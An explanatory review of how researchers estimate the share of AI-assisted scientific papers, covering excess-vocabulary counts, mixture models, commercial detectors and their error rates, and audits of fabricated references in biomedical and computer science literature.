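Authors may forget or hide that they used a language model, but the model often leaves traces in the text. In 2024, the word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected from its earlier trend. The word is weak evidence that any one paper is AI-assisted, because people used it before ChatGPT existed. But across a million abstracts, researchers can use such a jump to estimate how much text is AI-assisted.

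### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from Covid studies that compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it, then drew a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares and extended it to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

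The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than the trend line predicted. If language models caused that excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts were AI-assisted. The true share is probably higher, because AI-assisted abstracts add nothing to the excess if they lack the word or if their authors would have used it anyway.

Vocabulary shifts every year, so the researchers ran the same comparison for each year from 2013. Until 2019, no word rose more than one percentage point above its trend line. The pandemic brought up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all tied to a subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and a new research subject would not explain most of them, because 379 were style words that fit any topic, mostly verbs and adjectives.

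A single word gives a low bound, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The share of abstracts containing any of 291 rarer marker words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights", the excess was 13.4 points. The paper averages the two to estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers each year, so this amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

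The bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, 25% for the journal *Sensors*, and 41% for computational papers from China. Some of this variation may come from differences in editing rather than use, since native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices. Kobak and colleagues therefore suspected that the true overall rate was closer to their highest bounds, above 30%.

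*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) applied the same idea to full texts in all disciplines by searching Dimensions, a large publication database. It assumed that each word group's fastest yearly growth before ChatGPT had continued through 2023 and 2024, which makes its estimate of excess use conservative. On that assumption, about 850,000 articles from 2024 would have contained at least two of eight marker words. The actual number was 1.58 million, an excess equal to 12.2% of that year's articles. The words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs would not be expected to overuse, showed an excess of only 0.6%, so a change in how Dimensions indexes full text can't explain much of the result.

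When Gray ran the eight-word search on titles and abstracts alone, the excess was 1.4%. Marker words have more chances to appear in a longer text, so figures for abstracts and full papers are not comparable even when the method is the same.

### Fitting a blend of human and machine text

Anyone who knew how often marker words occur in AI-assisted text could calculate its share directly instead of settling for a lower bound. Let q be the share of documents that contain a given word, p the share expected without language models, and m the share among AI-assisted documents. The word then works as a test with sensitivity m and false-alarm rate p, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the share s of documents that are AI-assisted:

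s = (q − p) / (m − p)

Kobak and colleagues do not need to know m. Since m − p is at most 1, the gap q − p is at most s.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate m by producing machine text themselves. The paper covers 1.12 million preprints and journal articles from January 2020 to September 2024. An earlier version of their method was applied to peer reviews. According to Gray's summary of that work, some adjectives became ten to thirty times more common in reviews for AI conferences in 2023, while reviews for the Nature portfolio of journals showed no such pattern.

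The procedure uses papers from 2020 as the human sample. To make the machine sample, the researchers had a model reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines and then write a full paragraph from each outline. This keeps the content roughly constant and imitates an author who sketches the argument and has ChatGPT write the prose. Prompting with only a title would have produced unrealistic papers with invented results. The researchers then counted how often each word occurred in human sentences and in machine sentences. For a new batch of papers, the program calculates how probable each sentence would be under each set of frequencies. It then picks the mix, say 80% human and 20% machine, that makes the whole batch most probable.

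To test the method, the researchers mixed human text from 2022 with known amounts of machine text, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. On real papers from November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the method estimated that 2.4% of abstract text in computer science and 3.4% in the Nature portfolio was machine-written, which roughly indicates its false-alarm level. By September 2024 the estimates for abstracts had reached 22.5% in computer science, 8.9% in the Nature portfolio and 7.7% in mathematics.

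These percentages refer to sentences, although people often quote them as shares of papers. If every author had a model rewrite one sentence in five, the method would return 20% even though every paper was AI-assisted. It also barely detects light corrections. When the researchers had a model proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point.

The machine sample is the weak point because nobody knows which models scientists used or what prompts they gave them. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of human sentences and 9% of sentences in a new batch. If it occurs in 25% of the machine sample, the formula gives an AI-written share of (9 − 5)/(25 − 5), or 20%. If a different prompt yields a machine sample with the word in only 15% of sentences, the same batch gives (9 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 40%.

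Published estimates differ by about that much. For computer science abstracts on the preprint server arXiv in early 2024, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated 35% and Liang's group estimated 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the disagreement to the choice of prompts and models.

### Turning the lower bound into an estimate

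Holzwarth and her co-authors, two of whom had worked on the 13.5% figure, found a way to do without a machine sample. They don't know m either, but it is a share and cannot exceed 1. Replacing m with 1 makes the denominator as large as it can be, so

s = (q − p) / (m − p) ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For biomedical abstracts published in December 2025, the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts that 33% should contain the word "these". The actual share was 50%. The simple gap is 17 points, and the sharper bound is

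(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

The abstracts without "these" give the same bound. Their share should have been 67% but was 50%, a quarter lower. Only abstracts that went through a model could have left this group, so at least a quarter of the abstracts that would otherwise have lacked "these" went through one. If authors who would have written "these" anyway were as likely to use a model as those who wouldn't have, at least a quarter of all abstracts went through one.

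The bound is tight only if nearly all AI-assisted text contains the word, which isn't true of "these". A large set of words comes much closer to meeting this condition, because a text needs to contain only one of them. If the set is too small, the bound is still loose. The 200 rarest marker words give a bound of only 11% for the same abstracts. As the researchers add more common words, m approaches 1, but so does p, because human authors use some of these words too. The denominator then becomes so small that tiny errors in p change the result substantially. Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 cut-offs for how common a word could be, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one with the highest bound. They treat this bound as an estimate of the share itself.

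They applied this to 1.19 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's full-text archive. The estimated share of AI-assisted papers was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with 89% in December 2025. Wang Fang (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a news article for *China Science Daily*, that Kobak at first thought his team had miscalculated, but accepted the figure after repeated checks.

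Longer sections are more likely to contain both AI edits and marker words, so the researchers also analysed random 255-word extracts, about the length of an abstract. The table gives the estimated share of AI-assisted text in December 2025.

| Part of the paper | Entire section | 255-word extract |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
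| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the headline figure. Nearly nine in ten papers showed signs of language-model use somewhere, but only about four in ten randomly chosen passages did. Part of that gap may arise because a short passage can contain no marker words even if a model helped write it, but the gap is also consistent with many authors using a model for only some paragraphs.

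Estimates by country for all of 2025 ranged from 85% for South Korea to 28% for the United Kingdom, with China at 82%, Taiwan at 80% and the United States at 39%. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world.

The sample covers only papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion, and fewer than a quarter of the articles in the original download had all four. Rates could be quite different in other kinds of biomedical article, and especially in other fields such as history or mathematics.

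### Why earlier figures were lower

Much of the difference comes from the formula. For abstracts from 2024, the simple gap gave 13.5%, while the new method gives 31%, close to what Kobak and colleagues had suspected. Using full papers instead of abstracts raises the 2024 estimate further, to 52%. Gray's estimate of 12.2% for the same year also came from full papers, but Gray used a simple gap and a generous baseline, and required two marker words.

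*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) scored 7.3 million full texts from four publishers (Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS) on how densely they used 228 words that had surged after 2022. It used neither a gap nor a machine sample. It estimated that 12% of articles showed the influence of language models in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues explain that this method compares the spread of scores before and after 2022 and attributes to AI only the part that no longer overlaps. They consider 57% an underestimate because an AI-assisted article counts as human if its score would have been normal for a human author. They are probably right, but Siler's articles came from many disciplines, so the difference in method may not explain all of the 20-point difference between his 2025 figure and theirs.

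### Borrowed words, avoided words and an ageing baseline

All the vocabulary methods assume that human writing would have continued along its old trend. But people who read a lot of machine prose may start to write like it. In these counts, a scientist who types "underscore" because she keeps seeing it looks the same as one who pasted the sentence from ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this and cite early evidence that it is happening in speech, but they expect the effect to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct use.

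Kousha and Thelwall, in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), found that the words used as markers of LLM writing now occur together. Nearly half of the 2024 papers in PubMed Central that used any of their terms also used "underscore", compared with between 3% and 14% in 2022. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 to 0.45. This is some evidence that the words come from LLMs rather than from people picking up fashionable vocabulary. A model that edits a whole manuscript would produce such clusters, while people who pick up an occasional word would not obviously do so. Still, someone who reads enough machine prose might absorb the entire style, so the clustering does not rule out human imitation.

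Other authors avoid the words, which makes the estimates too low. Gray notes that after several widely discussed studies named the most conspicuous markers in March and April 2024, the use of some of them abruptly levelled off or fell in new preprints, while less famous markers kept rising. Gray restricted the analysis to words that had shown no such break, and suggests that words which models *under*use might be better evidence in future. It is harder for an author to add the words a model left out in a natural way than to delete "delve".

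As time passes, it becomes harder to know what people would have written without language models, and Holzwarth's figures show how much the estimates depend on this. For the country comparison, she and her colleagues used one fixed set of marker words, and 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimate from that set was 68%, which implies that the old trend predicted that about 84% would. If changes in human vocabulary alone had raised the expected share to 90%, the estimate would fall to (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10, or 50%.

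The British estimate of 28% is even more sensitive to error, because British authors already used these words so often. The trend implies an expected share of about 93%, and the observed share was 95%. A one-point error in the expected share would move the estimate by roughly ten points.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true AI-assisted share to within two percentage points every time. But in the simulation they knew the human word frequencies, and these did not change. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a straight line from 2022 still describes human writing in December 2025. Surveys offer some outside support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. A paper with five authors is AI-assisted if even one of them uses a model to help write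 it, so the share of AI-assisted papers could plausibly be somewhat higher than the share of users.

### Detectors that label single documents

Detectors try to identify which papers are AI-assisted, which vocabulary counts cannot do. Most are language models trained on examples of human and machine text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that the commercial detector Pangram cuts a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall score and a label. Recent versions have labels for fully human, AI-assisted and fully AI-generated text. GPTZero, a competitor, sorts texts into human, mixed and AI.

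Detector scores are easy to misread. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" on a student's essay. The number could be the probability that a model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks machine-made. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) reports a fraction of text. Noichl ran the MELD detector on 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021, and by 2026 about 12% of the text scored above his threshold. The share of papers with at least one such passage could be much higher.

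To estimate a rate for a whole collection from labels, researchers decide which labels count as positive, calculate the share of documents that have them, and correct for the detector's errors. The choice of labels alone can change the result a great deal. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Few were flagged as "AI", but the false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. In the newspaper study, Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, even though the researchers had chosen only articles that Pangram placed near one end of its scale. Pangram labeled 108 of those 118 articles AI and GPTZero labeled them human.

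Texts from before ChatGPT are the best available check on false positives, because almost any flag among them is an error. Accuracy in a laboratory test is no substitute, as Askitas (2025) shows in *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*. He trained a classifier to distinguish economics abstracts from versions polished by GPT-3.5, and it was 97% accurate on examples it had not seen in training. But it also flagged a steady 13% of real abstracts from before March 2023, his cut-off date. After that date, the flagged share rose to more than 32%. Correcting for false positives, and assuming the classifier caught every AI-assisted abstract, gives an AI-assisted share of (0.32 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 22%. Askitas's other methods gave 16% to 19%.

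The best commercial detectors now have far fewer false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before ChatGPT, and it flagged two as AI-generated. A freely available detector in the same study flagged 1,593. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human texts and 200 fully machine-written ones, some of them research abstracts.

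### What detectors miss

However, fully machine-written text is easier to detect than machine-revised text, and scientists mostly use models to revise their own writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rework these 306. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed 3% of the results and GPTZero missed 16%. When it only improved the existing abstract, Pangram missed 36% and GPTZero missed 62%. Both missed at least 96% of the machine-revised abstracts after these were run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection.

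Among the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The gap may reflect how often each detector misses AI-assisted text. In the experiment, Pangram caught 64.4% of the lightly revised abstracts and GPTZero 37.6%. If all the AI-assisted abstracts were similar light revisions and false positives are still negligible, the corrected rates are 23.1% (14.9 / 0.644) and 23.7% (8.9 / 0.376). If models had instead written all of them from scratch, the corrected rates would be 15.3% and 10.6%. The close agreement in the first case fits with authors mostly using AI for revision, but with so few abstracts and only one rewriting model, it could be a coincidence. Corrections of this kind also cannot identify authors who used a humanizer.

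The share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged also differed widely between fields, at 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Pangram caught 92% of revised theology abstracts and 74% of revised chemistry ones, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from a real difference in AI use. It could also come from false positives, if theologians' own writing has changed recently in ways that the older abstracts don't reflect.

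### Detectors and new models

A detector's sensitivity can also drop sharply when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors on the results and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

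A detector trained on rewrites from the same model version it was tested on caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions, as is usual when a model has just come out, still caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI versions also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, which is a problem for anyone using one detector to study several years of literature.

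Covering all the versions at once makes detection less accurate. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors and counted an abstract as AI-rewritten if any of them flagged it, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

They also tested Pangram, version 3.3.2. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, while the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Rewrites by newer models were not consistently harder to detect. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites a miss rate of 0.14% for version 3.3 from a different evaluation, so researchers cannot rely on a single published sensitivity for a detector. The table lists Pangram's error rates.

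| Study | Texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Mixed genres, fully machine-written | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013–15, newly written by AI | 0 of 306 | 3% |
| Karr and colleagues | The same abstracts, revised by AI | 0 of 306 | 36% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | *PNAS* abstracts, rewritten from key points | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
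| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Web pages; non-English machine text | 2 of 20,100 | 29% |

Missed detections are now the larger problem for estimating prevalence. Suppose Pangram flags 15% of a journal's abstracts. The true rate would be about 16% if all the AI-assisted abstracts came from GPT-5, but about 74% if they all came from Muse-Glimmer. To choose between these figures, researchers would have to know how often authors use each model. Liang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their machine sample. Comparisons between fields are also less reliable, because Pangram missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences but 27% in the social sciences.

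An editor judging individual manuscripts cares more about false positives. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. On a track of that size, a false-positive rate of 0.02% would probably affect no one, but a rate of 11.9% would wrongly flag around a hundred papers. But the low rate comes from *PNAS* abstracts the journal had already edited, and conference submissions are more varied.

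### Authors who write in a second language

AI detectors used to produce many false positives on writing by non-native English speakers. Schnell recounts an experiment in which Weixin Liang, who later led the study of scientific papers, and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After AI had polished the essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6% on average. Newer detectors seem to do better. According to the study of the book market, Pangram reduced its false positives on non-native English in the version it released in May 2026, but a detector with a low average false-positive rate can still have a higher rate for one group.

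Another explanation for the country differences in the vocabulary studies is that these studies compare each country with its own past, and the countries started at different levels. Before ChatGPT, authors in countries without a native English-speaking majority used the marker words less. In 2022, 79% of their papers contained at least one word from Holzwarth's fixed set, compared with 92% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the shares were 95% and 96%.

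Many of these authors have good reason to use a model, since most widely read journals publish in English and researchers who grew up with another language spend more time or money on polishing their prose. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, used word frequencies to identify AI-assisted abstracts among about two million preprints. Authors posted more papers after their first AI-assisted one than comparable authors who had none. The increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the preprint server, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of this may be an artefact, since people entering a productive period have more chances to post an abstract that the method picks up.

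Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, classified 69,209 papers in health informatics and found that the AI-assisted ones more often had first authors from outside the English-speaking world but gathered early citations at about the same rate as the others. They argue that editors should judge whether a paper is accurate and well supported, not whether a model helped write it. Fluent prose has become a poor guide to either quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among ordinary preprints but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones.

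Vocabulary counts and detectors do not measure accuracy. In the *China Science Daily* article, Gray points out that current tools cannot distinguish between a paper written entirely by a model and one whose grammar a model corrected. Gray's own paper mentions a finding that marker words are more common in articles later retracted, but this correlation cannot show how many AI-assisted papers contain something false.

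AI assistance is far more common in biomedical papers than detected fabricated references are. Holzwarth estimates that 89% of biomedical papers were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, while the *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026. Even if language models produced all of those references, only about one AI-assisted paper in 250 had a fabricated reference that the audit caught.

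## Checking every reference against bibliographic indexes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, chose to check references to measure how much false machine output ends up in real documents, because a cited work either exists or does not. Judging most other claims in a paper takes an expert, but a program can run millions of searches in public indexes, which list most scholarly works.

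The program reports only whether it found a matching record, not whether the work exists, and a genuine reference can go unmatched for many reasons.

### From a PDF to a verdict

The program first has to find the reference list and split it into entries. This is easy when authors supply source files with structured reference lists, as they did for 60.9% of the arXiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues checked. For the rest, the researchers used GROBID, which extracts references from PDFs. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that GROBID often stopped at a page break in the conference papers they studied, and sometimes returned only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. The test can't flag a fabricated reference that the program missed, so these failures lower its sensitivity.

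Next, the program separates the title from the authors, year and journal. Mistakes here tend to lower specificity, because a garbled title matches nothing. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references from 50 survey papers on AI and could not match 939 of them, or 17%. By the paper's own breakdown, 737 of the 939 were real works whose text had come out of the PDF corrupted. Another 154 had DOIs that led nowhere, some of them because the extraction had cut off the end. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the indexes. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

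The search itself looks for the closest title on record. A common measure of closeness counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title)

If an author cites "Deep learning" as "Deep lerning", the similarity is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92. A second missing letter lowers it to 0.85, which is below the minimum of 0.9 that Sakai and colleagues required. A long title can differ by a whole word and still pass.

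Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, used about the same threshold. Only 0.4% of references to real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with half of the references that language models had generated. But 0.4% of the 2.2 million references in their main collection would be almost 9,000 false flags. After they filtered out extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained, and sixteen people spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 1,301 were real publications, 490 pointed to websites, software or other non-academic sources, and 739 were untraceable or seriously wrong. This means 71% of the flags were false alarms.

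Reference-checking pipelines usually remove non-academic sources, repair badly parsed titles and search again, often in Google Scholar, which covers more than the curated indexes. The broader search finds genuine works that those indexes lack, but it can also let fabrications through. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) describes a cited work that was missing from where it had supposedly appeared, but whose title was on ResearchGate, a site where people can upload papers without verification. The upload had empty figures, used bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and was dated the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

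Ready-made checkers still need a person to review their results. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 71 genuine and 33 faulty references. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 genuine ones. At that rate, it would flag about 25 references in a flawless list of 50. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 genuine references and missed 15 faulty ones. Asking a chatbot to check references is no better. Xu and colleagues gave 13 language models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing.

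### Measuring the rise above a baseline

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of unmatched references each month and attributed any excess over the share before language models spread to fabrication, so they did not have to judge individual references. Their data covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science), and PubMed Central. For PubMed Central, they used a 10% random sample of recent papers.

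The researchers first searched for each title in a combined copy of two large free indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of references unmatched. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, and the unmatched share fell to 2.33%. Better title extraction and a second search reduced it to 1.54%, which is still about 1.7 million references, far too many to treat as fabrications. Finally, they looked up the remainder in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had consistently cited the same title. The second rule keeps real but poorly indexed works, though it also accepts a fabrication that several authors have copied.

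The unmatched share was fairly stable in all four archives until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The table shows the estimated excess in August 2025, the last month of data.

| Archive | Papers | References | Excess share of references | Excess number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
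| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extended these trends to December and estimated that the four archives took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total. Its sample contains only about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is fewer than 800, so the figure of 8,140 appears to be a projection from the sample to the whole archive. Any error in the PubMed Central baseline would therefore be magnified about tenfold in the 2025 estimate.

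The two SSRN figures are harder to reconcile. If 767 references were 1.91% of the total, SSRN papers had about 40,000 references that August, roughly a tenth of their monthly average over the study. The researchers got SSRN's references from Crossref, the registry where publishers send their DOI records, and a delay in those records might explain the difference. If so, the SSRN rate may come from an unusual part of the archive, but SSRN contributes so little to the total that this hardly affects the estimate for 2025.

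Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because they counted only invented titles. A reference that attaches invented authors to a real title passes their check.

### Many lightly affected papers

Most of the excess came from papers with a small share of unmatched references, rather than from a few papers with mostly invented bibliographies. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. arXiv and bioRxiv showed similar patterns. On SSRN, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points, so heavily affected papers are a larger part of the problem there.

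Fabricated references were also more common in subfields with more AI-assisted text. Zhao and colleagues estimated each subfield's use of language models from the wording of arXiv abstracts and compared it with the subfield's excess of unmatched references. The correlation was 0.441, so differences in estimated AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields (r² = 0.19). Subfields also differ in how well the indexes cover them and in how experienced their authors are, and either could produce part of the correlation. But the relationship also held between individual papers. That would be expected if authors who have a model write their prose often ask it for references too, although only asking for references creates fabricated ones.

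To find out who cites these references, the researchers needed to separate fabrications from ordinary matching failures without knowing which was which. They did this with probabilities. Suppose that 1% of references were unmatched before language models, and that 1.4% are unmatched in some later month. An unmatched reference from that month then has a probability p of 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of being a fabrication, and a probability q of 71% of being an ordinary failure. For matched references, both are zero. The regression is

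author's trait = average for the field and month + β × p + θ × q + error

where the trait might be the number of papers the author had published. β estimates how authors who cite fabricated references differ from other authors in the same field and month, and θ does the same for authors whose references failed to match for ordinary reasons. The method assumes that ordinary failures still come from the same kinds of authors as before.

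By this estimate, last authors whose papers had fabricated references had published less by the end of 2022 than comparable authors. They had 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Fabrication was also more common in papers with one or few authors. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they may be less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist. Small teams also have fewer people who might notice.

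By 2025 this gap in output had mostly closed. Relative to the comparison group, the output of authors who cited fabricated references had grown by a factor of 1.3 in PubMed Central and 3.1 on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of inaccurate work. But people with few papers in 2022 were often at the start of their careers and would have published more by 2025 anyway. Isolating the effect of the models would require a comparison with authors at the same career stage.

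Names in the fabricated references were 22% less likely than names in real references to match any existing author, so many are probably invented. Where they did match, the credited researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references, and a slightly larger share had male names. Niimi's experiment suggests a reason for the tilt towards prominent researchers, which is that models reproduce a bibliographic record better the more often it appears in their training text. The real references in the affected papers also tended to credit prominent researchers. If models suggested many of these too, they may be shifting much more credit to prominent researchers through real references than through fabricated ones.

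### The Lancet audit

Topaz and colleagues instead decided case by case whether a reference was fabricated. They worked with PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references, 97.1 million of them with a DOI or PubMed number that their system could look up. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The system retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two differed and the mismatch remained after several filters, the system searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a title found in none of them as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong identifier as a reference error.

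The 28.5 million references without a usable identifier, 23% of the total, were never checked. They may well include a disproportionate number of fabrications, because AI-fabricated references often have a DOI that does not resolve or no DOI at all. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made this argument and described a materials science paper with nine apparently fabricated references whose DOIs did not resolve.

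At the reported precision of 91%, about 360 of the 4,046 flags would have been wrong, or roughly one for every 270,000 references checked. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers validated their approach on 500 records. If all 500 were flagged references, the precision estimate has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical review organisation Cochrane, said that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods, which makes the validation hard to assess.

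False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the tenfold rise in the share of affected papers, unless precision fell sharply over the period. The average number of fabricated references per affected paper also grew, from 1.1 in 2023 (about 4 fabricated references and 3.5 affected papers per 10,000 papers) to 1.6 in early 2026 (56.9 and 36.1). Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two.

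In one extreme case, 18 of the 30 references checked in a paper on a urinary diversion technique were fabricated. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Topaz told Retraction Watch that papers like this should be retracted if the false references are central to their conclusions. He favoured correcting papers with one or two incidental false references, many of which he considered honest mistakes.

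Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and other articles had 10.6. The researchers found this 57% difference especially worrying because doctors rely on reviews. But reviews usually have much longer reference lists, so a rate per reference would be a fairer comparison.

The University of Eastern Finland reports that, as of February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. That leaves about 45 papers with some publisher response. The newest papers had been out for only a few weeks, but the audit also covered papers up to three years old.

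### Computer science conferences

Several groups checked references in computer science conference papers in 2026. Researchers in this field publish much of their work in conference proceedings, they adopted language models early, and a few indexes list most of the papers they cite. Every affected paper in the published proceedings had passed peer review.

Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including their workshops. They looked only at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, because there are good lists of what those venues have published. Of the 741,656 references in the papers, 4,104 failed to match, across 2,950 papers. The researchers checked each of these papers by hand, stopping when they found a fabricated reference. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, or 10%. The share was only 5%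 among papers with a single unmatched reference, but all ten papers with nine or more were affected, and random parsing errors rarely cause that many mismatches in one paper.

Bienz and colleagues used a program that flagged every reference without an exact match, with no similarity threshold. They checked the 5 to 10 flags in a typical paper by hand. If web searches turned up nothing, they opened the cited volume and looked at the pages where the article should have been. They found no fabricated references in the 2021 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, but found 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. One 2025 paper had false or reworded titles in over half of its references.

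In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked references with their own program, RefChecker, which searched the web again for those it could not resolve. They counted references to works that do not exist and references that give a real work a substantially wrong author list, but not wrong years or venues. About one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were likely one of these two kinds.

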